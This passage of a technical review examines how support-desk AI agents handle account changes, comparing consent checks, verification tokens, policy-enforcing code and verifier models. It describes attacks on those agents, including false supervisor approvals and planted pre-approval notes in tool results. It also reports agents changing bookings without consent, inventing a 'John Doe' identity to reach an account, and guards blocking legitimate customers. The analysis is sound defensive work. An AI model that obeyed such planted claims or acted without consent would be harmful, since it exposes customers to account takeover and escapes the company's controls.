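Concordat's score of zero unconfirmed changes is weak evidence, because the library and the scoring used the same keyword test to decide whether a customer had said yes. The standard agent's failures are more informative. One scripted complaint led it to make an unconfirmed change in about a quarter of runs with either model, while with Haiku it made none when customers were cooperative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes and found only two that arguably gave consent, both using "go ahead". In the first Haiku test, the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change.

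The difference in tasks passed could be chance for both models, but Concordat's losses with Haiku have a visible cause. In 11 of the 13 runs where only the standard agent succeeded, the Concordat agent met repeated refusals and handed the customer over to a human, while the standard agent made the change without getting a yes. Sikaroudi then told the agent that pushback is no reason for a transfer, and with GPT-4.1 the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one (7 compared with 11). Because the model changed along with the instructions, the test can't show how much the new wording helped.

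The test included no impostors, false claims or attackers who adapted to refusals. The protocol also had no identity check, so the results cover consent but not account takeover. One yes from the customer unlocked every tool that changes a booking until the customer's next message, so an agent could get a yes to one change and make another.

### Account recovery in a dozen lines

Concordat's refund agent records that a conversation is "verified" but not which account the verification was for. If a later tool accepted an account number, a caller could pass the check on one account and act on another. Account recovery needs a record that includes the evidence for the verification. In the sketch below, that record is a token of type `Verified`.

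```
send_code(account):
    code[account] = new random code, valid for 10 minutes
    send code[account] to contact_on_file(account)

check_code(account, reply) -> Verified:
    refuse if the account has had too many wrong replies
    refuse, and count a wrong reply, unless reply matches an unexpired code[account]
    delete code[account]
    return Verified(account, expires in 10 minutes)

change_email(token: Verified, new_address):
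    refuse if token has expired or been used
    mark token as used
    set the email address on token.account to new_address
```

Only `check_code` can create a `Verified` token, and `change_email` requires one. In many languages, the compiler can enforce both rules throughout the company's own code, but not on the model, which produces text and could write something that looks like a token. The software therefore has to keep the real tokens itself, give the agent at most a reference to one, and check on each call that the reference belongs to the current conversation.

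If a caller claims that a supervisor has already approved the change, the agent may accept the claim, but it still can't call `change_email` without a token, and no function issues a token based on a caller's claim. If supervisors can approve such changes, the company needs a separate function that reads the approval from its own records.

A caller who wants the code sent to a new address also fails, because `send_code` doesn't accept one. By Meta's account, the system in the Instagram takeovers failed to compare the requester's address with the one on file. The sketch doesn't need that comparison because it uses only the contact on file. It is still vulnerable if an attacker has already changed that contact through another channel, as Clorox alleges happened at its help desk. A real version of `contact_on_file` should therefore ignore recently changed contacts.

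A caller who passes the check on their own account can't get the agent to change somebody else's, because `change_email` takes the account from the token. The worst result is an unwanted change to the caller's own account. Agents can also try to act on something that isn't the customer's when there is no attacker. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a rule checker in front of five Qwen models on τ²-bench. The checker stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which would have acted on something that didn't belong to the customer.

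Reusing an old approval fails because the token expires and works only once. The software marks the token as used before it changes the address, so an error halfway through can't leave a usable token behind. Sankar and colleagues likewise record a single-use operation before it runs, in case an agent repeats it after an unclear result. In *NOMOS*, a confirmation also covers only one attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new confirmation. As a result, an honest customer will occasionally have to repeat a step because of a technical fault.

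### What the types leave open

The sketch leaves out the customer's consent. A second token, tied to the account and both email addresses, could record it. Sankar and colleagues use a similar record, tied to the exact action, its details, the current state of the database and what the customer saw. But something still has to decide whether a reply like "just do it" counts as consent, and their proofs don't cover that decision. In their tests, a separate model stood in for a confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

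Sikaroudi's keyword test, by contrast, is too simple. It rejects "go ahead" and would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button next to the exact change, which avoids the problem because nobody has to interpret the customer's words.

A thief who has the owner's phone still gets a genuine token, and so does a caller who tricks the owner into revealing the verification code.

Code enforces a rule as written, even if it isn't the rule the company wanted. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that a system design called Agentic Redux preserves its declared rules even when an attacker controls what the agents propose. The proof doesn't cover whether those rules are well chosen, and the system enforces bad rules too.

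Models often make such errors when they write the rules. In *NOMOS*, a model translated two τ²-bench policies into candidate rules. Of these, 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 shop rules had structural defects. One shop rule required authentication before every tool call, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have authenticated. A phone-company rule about overdue bills was reversed and would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that ended correctly.

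Rules that allow too much can go unnoticed until an attack, while rules that block too much are fairly easy to find because honest customers can't complete their requests. In another *NOMOS* test, on a simulated Slack workspace, a rule never applied because it looked for information that the tool's calls never contained. Planted instructions then led to a harmful action in 15 of 105 cases. A broader rule stopped all 15, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. *Soteria* also describes correcting wrong rules and adding missing ones during an audit of its results.

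Someone who has lost both their phone and their old mailbox can't get a token from `check_code`. The company will want another way to help them, perhaps a selfie video or an employee's decision. If that route also produces a `Verified` token, `change_email` will accept either token, and attackers will use whichever route is easier. Callers in the Princeton SIM-swap test got through this way, failing the PIN check and then passing a weaker one.

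A separate type for exceptions would limit the damage. It could allow a new email address only after several days have passed and a notice has gone to every contact method already on the account. But the person who grants the exception can still be fooled, and the software may let that person override its rules. Sterling, for example, lets a human supervisor commit changes that break the declared rules, as long as the decisions are in the right format.

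### Turning a written policy into code

A developer can write three recovery functions by hand, but a whole support policy is harder to write as code. The airline policy in τ²-bench, for example, runs to 1,242 words. Several research groups have tried to translate such policies into code that checks each tool call before it runs.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that turns company policy into code that checks an agent's tool calls. A language model first matches each policy statement to the tools it governs and lists example requests that obey or break it. An employee can correct this list. A model then turns the examples into software tests and writes a guard function for each tool, revising the function until it passes the tests or reaches the attempt limit. When the agent proposes a tool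 call, the guard either allows it or returns an explanation of the broken rule.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) expresses the policy as logical conditions instead. Before each tool call, a model reads the conversation and fills in the relevant facts, such as when the customer booked. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then determines whether the call is consistent with the policy. If it isn't, the agent gets up to three chances to revise its plan.

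Automatically translating the policy into code worked poorly. The first attempts produced code with syntax errors, and later ones left out many of the rules. A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines that seemed to cover 95% of the policy, but one of its rules allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking without forbidding it afterwards. The solver therefore found no contradiction in a late cancellation and allowed it. Winston and colleagues eventually corrected the rules by hand.

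The third system, FORGE (first called PCAS), comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). FORGE records every message, tool call and result, along with which earlier events each one could have depended on. Its policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule might derive "deny" for any cancellation that has no earlier lookup of the same reservation. If the rules derive a denial, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why.

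All three run before the action takes effect, but their guarantees differ. ToolGuard's guards are ordinary code, so their decisions are easy to inspect, but nothing proves that the code matches the policy. The best guards passed an average of 82% of 61 handwritten tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. They wrongly blocked permitted requests more often than they allowed forbidden ones, which is inconvenient for customers but safer for their accounts than the opposite error.

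The solver reasons correctly from the facts and rules it receives, but it allows a call if any possible values for the unknown facts would make the call legal. It can therefore allow an illegal call when a fact is missing. Winston and colleagues reduce this risk by listing the facts the model must supply for each tool. The rule checker of Sankar and colleagues is safer here because it denies a call whenever a fact it needs is missing.

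FORGE guarantees that a call its rules deny will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. Sankar and colleagues go further and prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that their checker applies its rules exactly as their formal definitions require. Their approach depends on the same two conditions, and the proof doesn't show that the rules express what the company meant.

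### What the tests of these systems found

| System | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | Success on 22 airline tasks with a forbidden request, one try | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| ToolGuard | The same tasks, all of ten tries | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| Solver-checked rules | Share of airline changes that were invalid | About 50% | 29% |
| FORGE | Success on 50 airline tasks, one try | 74.7% | 81.5% |
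| FORGE | Success on 114 shop tasks, one try | 86.3% | 87.4% |

These numbers aren't comparable across systems because the tests used different models and tasks. In all 22 of ToolGuard's tasks, the customer wanted something forbidden, which gave a guard more opportunity to help. Kang and colleagues later compared ToolGuard directly with a second model that reads the conversation.

The solver's 29% seems to include any change that the benchmark didn't expect, which may be why it looks high for a system that checks every change. Some of these changes were probably mistakes that no policy rule covers, such as booking the wrong flight. With the solver, the agent made fewer correct changes but had a slightly higher overall success rate.

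FORGE's airline gain came from two of the three models. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. Earlier results for the system showed larger gains. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the first version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, and *NOMOS* cites a rise from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks. The later test, with all 164 tasks, is a better guide to what a company could expect.

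FORGE blocked 246 tool calls in 1,968 conversations with ordinary simulated customers. Of these, 85 lacked a required lookup, authentication or confirmation, including 27 shop calls made without confirmation and 18 made before authentication. The agent still completed the task in 160 of the 199 conversations where FORGE blocked a call. Palumbo and colleagues also found two unguarded shop runs in which the agent changed an address without asking for confirmation and still received full marks.

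None of these customer-service tests included an impostor trying to take over an account. The attack results come from other tests, mostly of instructions planted in documents or tool results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Sankar and colleagues also tested direct attacks, where the request itself contains the harmful instructions. Their checker cut the attack success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. But in this setup it let agents read records and not change them, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the phone-company part, where legitimate tasks rarely needed a change, their success rate stayed at 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Account recovery always needs a change, so a support desk couldn't get the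 same protection with so little effect on legitimate tasks.

Checking tool calls also does not stop the agent from causing harm through its replies. In the customer-service and travel parts of that test, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checker and 41.0% without it.

### Facts that exist only in the conversation

A database can show when a customer booked a flight, but only the conversation shows whether they agreed to cancel it or why they wanted to. Each system has to get such facts from text that the caller helped to write.

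ToolGuard passes the chat history to its guards, so their code can look for the customer's consent. If the guards can't check a rule from the history, the tool call or a lookup, ToolGuard archives it with an explanation for a human reviewer. Following that rule is then left to the agent's judgement. Zwerdling and colleagues give no separate figure for how accurately the guards recognise consent.

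Solver-checked rules depend on a model to extract the facts correctly. If a caller falsely claims that a supervisor has approved an exception and the model records the approval as real, the solver will apply the rules correctly but to a false fact. Winston and colleagues did not test the system against customers who were trying to mislead the model.

FORGE handles consent differently in its two customer-service policies. Its airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages without linking it to a particular reservation, so a yes to one cancellation could authorise another. A single-use token prevents this kind of reuse. The shop rules are stricter and accept an earlier yes only if the agent's proposal matched the details of the call and concerned the same order.

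The shop rules also restrict switching between accounts. A call that names a user must name one who has authenticated, and if two users authenticate in the same conversation, the agent can act only for the first. This could inconvenience a couple sharing one chat, but it is a sensible default when the software can't tell whether the second login comes from a partner or a thief.

FORGE can call a language model from inside a rule to make judgements that fixed rules can't express. In one example, the model checks whether a message reveals why somebody is unavailable. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can fail and that their error rate under attack is unknown.

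*NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so if the agent wrongly writes "the code matches", that statement can't count as evidence.

A company can also collect some of these facts outside the conversation, for instance by asking for the cancellation reason on a form, so that code receives a definite answer. The form can't show whether the reason is true, though, and many customers will still explain in their own words, particularly on the phone.

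## Second models that read the conversation before an action

Before code can enforce a rule about consent, something has to decide whether the customer consented. One option is a dialogue verifier, a second language model that reads the conversation when the agent proposes an action and judges whether the action may go ahead. Unlike the agent, the verifier doesn't also have to serve the customer.

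### How PolicyGuard checks a call

Kang and colleagues described a verifier of this kind, PolicyGuard, in June 2026. It works between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes an account-changing call, such as a flight booking, and the system holds it. Lookups go straight through without a check.
2. The verifier receives the proposed call, the company's policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far with its tool results.
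3. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Some items need a tool result, such as a flight search. Others need something in the conversation, such as a yes after the agent has listed the full booking.
4. It either passes the call or blocks it and writes one to three sentences about what is missing.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. If not, the agent receives the message and can ask the missing question or do the missing lookup.

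For example, if the agent tries to book a flight without offering travel insurance or getting a confirmation, the message tells it to do both.

The verifier's instructions are to trust values that a tool result confirms, not values that the customer claims. But the checklist is advisory, so the verifier may pass a call with an unmet item if it judges that the policy doesn't require that item in this case. This avoids some pointless refusals, but an unmet item, even an identity check, may not stop a call.

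In the main tests, the verifier was the same model as the agent, so a stronger model wasn't simply correcting a weaker one.

### Airline results beside ToolGuard

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which checks calls with code generated from the policy, on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. In 24 tasks the agent should refuse a forbidden change, and in 26 it should make a permitted one. The table shows how many tasks the agent got right in all four tries. The last column shows how many account-changing calls each guard blocked during the 26 permitted tasks.

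| Agent | Guard | All tasks | Forbidden (of 24) | Permitted (of 26) | Calls blocked on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 46% | 18 | 5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 21 | 5 | 161 of 219 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 | 95 of 233 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 23 | 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 | 203 of 258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 24 | 15 | 93 of 255 |
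| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 18 | 6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 19 | 3 | 150 of 202 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 24 | 6 | 164 of 296 |

PolicyGuard most clearly helped agents refuse forbidden requests. Across the three agents, it fixed 13 of these cases that the unguarded agent had handled unreliably, and it broke none. For permitted changes, it fixed seven cases and broke five, which is no clear effect.

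Some of the blocked calls in the last column were correctly blocked, because an agent may try to make a change the customer is entitled to before the customer has agreed to it. ToolGuard's blocks were harder to recover from than PolicyGuard's because its fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly. ToolGuard's blocks added about four to six messages between agent and customer to the average permitted task, compared with two to four for PolicyGuard.

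Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard with guards that received no conversation history, although its designers describe guards that do. This makes the comparison less fair to ToolGuard. The results are therefore better evidence that a guard needs the conversation history than that a model makes a better guard than code.

PolicyGuard also let through many calls that lacked a required lookup. On permitted tasks, the share of completed account-changing calls missing a required lookup fell from 14.7% to 4.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT-5.4. An attacker with a false story depends on these omissions, though an honest customer would rarely notice them.

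### Removing the conversation, and removing the second model

In the earlier test where Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from the verifier, which had no checklist, all 104 runs that required a change failed. But on forbidden requests, hiding the dialogue slightly improved the score, from 22 of 24 tasks to 23. A company that tested its verifier only with attackers could therefore conclude that it works well even if it also blocks every legitimate request.

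The researchers also tried having the agent review each held call itself, using the same policy and checklist, instead of using a separate verifier. This raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 4 points, from 46% to 50%, while a separate verifier raised it by 12 points. Both versions completed the same number of permitted tasks. The difference came from forbidden requests, where the agent handled 20 correctly when checking itself and 24 with the separate verifier.

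The gap is only four tasks, and it comes from a test of one model with one wording of the self-check. But it fits the purchasing-project experiments with external state, in which a model's own earlier replies strongly influenced what it did next.

### Can a caller persuade the verifier?

Kang and colleagues ran three attacks on the 24 forbidden tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. In the first, the customer insisted that a supervisor had approved the request by phone. In the second, the customer claimed to have passed the identity check and confirmed the action earlier in the session. In the third, the results of two lookup tools contained a planted note that an administrator had approved the change in advance. The table again counts tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four tries.

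| Attack | Unguarded | PolicyGuard without checklist | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| False supervisor approval | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| False earlier identity check | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Planted pre-approval | 16 | 23 | 22 |

The agent did better with PolicyGuard than without it under every attack. But the false claim of supervisor approval made the guarded agent fail three more tasks, while the unguarded agent failed no more than before. One possible explanation is that the agent's own mistakes were unrelated to the claim, but the claim led the verifier to allow some that it had been catching.

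Chance could also explain the drop, since a perfect score can only fall. A task fails if any of its four runs goes wrong, so as few as three bad runs out of 96 could have caused it. If the true failure rate were one task in 16 both with and without the claim, the guarded agent would get all 24 tasks right about a fifth of the time, and 21 or fewer right about as often. The version without the checklist lost one task under the false approval but gained one under each of the other attacks, which suggests that changes of about one task are noise.

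The verifier's written reasons for the failed runs would help show whether it had been persuaded. If it had, it would have marked a requirement as met because of the supervisor's approval. Kang and colleagues report auditing such reasons only for the tests with planted notes. In those tests, an account-changing call went through in 11 of 96 unguarded runs and 2 of 96 guarded ones. Neither of the two guarded cases resulted from the note. In one, the verifier had explicitly rejected the note, and in the other it made a separate mistake about eligibility.

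That is encouraging, but the instruction to trust tool results does not protect against text planted in them, so Kang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the notes they tested. A safer verifier would treat a booking date from the database as evidence and a free-text remark in the same record as an unverified claim.

The CRAFT tests are better evidence of persuasion. The actions CRAFT tries to trigger normally require account-changing calls, so the verifier probably approved most of the ten attacks that got past PolicyGuard. CRAFT also adapts its story to the agent's replies, while the three attacks above used fixed claims.

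A caller may be able to get an invalid action past the verifier by misleading only the agent. Even without an attack, the verifier twice approved invalid calls to the booking system because it relied on false statements by the agent. In one case the agent had stated that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and in the other that a flight existed on the requested date. The booking system rejected both calls. A caller who got the agent to repeat a false statement might exploit the same weakness, and a system that accepts any email address would not catch the error.

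Models that judge other kinds of dispute can also be influenced. *CriticaLLM* (2026) tested judge models in a tabletop role-playing game, where players used begging, flattery, humour and eight other tactics to try to get forbidden moves allowed. The judges usually refused, but Llama 3.3 allowed the moves much more often than Gemma 2. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models acting as legal judges were unstable when the order of the parties or their arguments changed, which should have made no legal difference. Callers choose what to raise first and what to repeat in the conversation a verifier reads, so a company should test the particular model it plans to use.

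### The same two guards at a simulated retailer

Hashemi Rad and colleagues rebuilt two guards, ToolGuard and PolicyGuard, for TACT-Bench, their simulated retailer, and tested them on six agents against a persistent attacker. The average failure rate fell from 39.3% without a guard to 30.9% with ToolGuard and 29.9% with PolicyGuard. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell only from 28.2% to 26.7% with ToolGuard and 25.3% with PolicyGuard. Because the rates also count cases where the agent withheld permitted help, a guard that stopped every forbidden action could still leave a high failure rate.

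The two guards differed much more in their effect on honest customers. In honest conversations, ToolGuard blocked between 0% and 5.9% of account-changing calls, depending on the agent, and PolicyGuard blocked between 18.4% and 38.3%. Some of PolicyGuard's blocks were justified, but in 8.1% of honest conversations it never approved a call that the customer was entitled to. Success on honest tasks rose by about 4 points on average with ToolGuard and fell by 6 with PolicyGuard.

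This is the opposite of the airline result, where ToolGuard blocked more. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used checks written specifically for the retailer's policy, whereas a model wrote ToolGuard's code. But the retailer's design probably explains much of the difference. The retailer records approved credits and contact changes on the customer's account, so code can look them up without interpreting the conversation. At the airline, by contrast, a cancellation may depend on a reason that only the customer can give. A company can therefore reduce its need for a verifier by recording approvals as data.

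PolicyGuard's blocks on honest customers were concentrated in a few tools, including those that send password-reset links and open account-recovery tickets. Both attackers and locked-out account owners want these tools. The verifier blocked some of these owners even though it had the right information.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how a verifier affects a whole conversation when the underlying agent is weak. It compared three designs on the airline and shop tasks in τ-bench. In the first, one model called the tools directly. In the second, the same model took three roles in turn, planning a step, proposing an action and checking it. The third added explicit safety rules to the checking role. The study covered 2,970 runs with GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

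The agent could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, but on a real support desk it would reward a caller for persisting.

Sah and colleagues counted safe successes separately from those in which the agent broke a rule on the way to the right result. Most successes were unsafe even with the safety rules. For GPT-OSS-20B at the shop, the overall success rate was 21.2% without a verifier and 21.5% with the safety rules, while safe successes rose only from 0% to 0.6% of runs. GLM-4-9B's safe successes rose more at the airline, from 0.7% to 4.7%, but its overall success rate fell from 28.7% to 25.3%.

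The verifier slowed agents down early in the conversation. After five turns on airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of tasks without a verifier and 9.3% with the safety rules. By the end, the rates were nearly equal, at 22.7% and 23.3%. Allowing more turns didn't make the results safe. In a separate test on shop tasks, success rose from 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, then stayed the same with limits up to 80. Safe success was near zero at every limit.

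Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't recover from a block, which their figures only partly support. Runs with a verifier rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, not far below the 21.3% for runs with neither. Success dropped to 7.7% in runs with both. The agents struggled even when nothing interrupted them, so the study provides little evidence of how a current leading model would respond to the same rejection message.

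In one shop conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details and asked for another way to verify. The customer had not lied or applied any pressure, but the agent made up an identity and looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the lookup tool accepted this identity and gave the agent access to an account. The run received full marks.

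This agent had no verifier, but the study's verifier might not have stopped it. The verifier's instructions required it to approve tools that search for a customer, since identification begins with a lookup. The printed prompt also has fields for the plan and the proposed action but not for the conversation, so the verifier may have had no way to check whether the customer had supplied the name. (In one published run it cited a booking date, so some of the history may have reached it.) At the shop, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs contained some invented or unsupported identifier.

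Sah and colleagues propose a rule in code that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier tool result. The first lookup needs an exception, because the name and postcode can come only from the customer. For that lookup, the code could instead require them to match something the customer typed. That would have stopped "John Doe", but not an impostor who knows a real customer's name and postcode.

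### Questions, warnings and pressure across turns

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) deals with agents that must choose between asking the customer a question and checking a fact. Its verifier can look things up but can't change anything. It must support each answer with a tool result, a calculation or a passage of policy, or report that the evidence is insufficient. Such a verifier would address PolicyGuard's two false approvals, because it could have checked the flight and the fare itself. Kang and colleagues suggest a similar improvement.

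Asking the customer is useful for settling what they want, such as which of two reservations to cancel, but much less so for verifying their identity, because a prepared impostor may have the answers ready.

A verifier that runs only before an account-changing call may also run too late to detect pressure building up. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a gate against manipulation that develops through a relationship, along with a test set of 1,000 five-turn conversations. Half keep the original scenarios' wording and half rephrase it, to test whether the gate depends on particular words. The scenarios include financial grooming and moves to private channels, so they are closer to romance fraud than to a support call about a forgotten password.

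Judging a conversation at every turn can produce many false alarms. *Beyond Detection* (2026) compared models judging a conversation turn by turn with the same models judging the full transcript. For Qwen2.5-7B, turn-by-turn judging raised the intervention rate by 85 percentage points in scam conversations, but also by 80 points in legitimate ones. This small model mostly became more likely to intervene, without getting much better at distinguishing scams from legitimate conversations. Honest callers to a support desk often sound frustrated or urgent, so a warning based on tone alone should lead to a further check rather than a refusal.

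The agent itself can also be trained to resist attacks. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, in simulated conversations with attackers, rewarding it for checking claims and penalising dangerous actions. This cut the success rate of attacks on the Chinese-language tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model wrongly refused only 5% of honest requests. In a smaller test, rewarding the outcome of the whole conversation instead of each step cut the share of claims the model checked from 25.2% to 14.2%, as it learned to refuse requests but not to verify claims. An attack success rate of 38.8% is still far too high for an agent that can change a recovery email without any other safeguard.

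### Cost, delay and the power to refuse

PolicyGuard is cheap to run, adding about one cent per conversation with GPT-5.4 and less than two cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, based on the totals that Kang and colleagues report. The delay is more noticeable. The average airline task went from 32 seconds to 45 with GPT-5.4, and from 68 to 112 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 typically took about eight seconds to approve an action, a tolerable wait in a chat but an awkward one on the phone.

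Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier removed almost all of the added time. It also reduced the number of forbidden tasks handled reliably from 24 to 22, still above the unguarded agent's 18. In *The Verifier Tax*, the three-role designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the simple agent, but that includes planning as well as checking.

For most companies, wrongly refusing customers will cost more than running the verifier. One airline customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and the PolicyGuard verifier blocked the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". In another case, it required the agent to formally offer insurance after the customer had already declined it. The agent completed both tasks in all four tries without PolicyGuard, but with it completed one task once and the other twice.

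These errors are one reason to let verifiers advise and have code make the decision. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model with 120 people. A manipulative AI steered their decisions 65.4% of the time. When the second model watched the conversation and sent private warnings that people were free to ignore, the rate fell to 30.4%. The influence of honest AI advisers fell by only 8.6 percentage points. In simulations, even second models much weaker than the manipulative AI helped.

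The people in that study could weigh a warning and had a reason to protect their own interests. A support agent under pressure from a caller may carry on despite the warning, as one did in the airline experiment, where a refused call went through if the agent tried it again. Warning the agent is therefore a poor substitute for blocking an action that would give somebody access to an account.

Kang and colleagues object that translating a policy into code can introduce errors. This objection is stronger for a rule about acceptable reasons for cancelling a flight than for an identity check, which only compares two numbers.

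For a sensitive change, a company can therefore let the verifier hold a tool call that the conversation doesn't support, without ever letting it waive the identity check enforced in code. When the verifier doubts only the customer's consent, the system could show a confirmation button instead of refusing, so the customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" would have needed only one more click.
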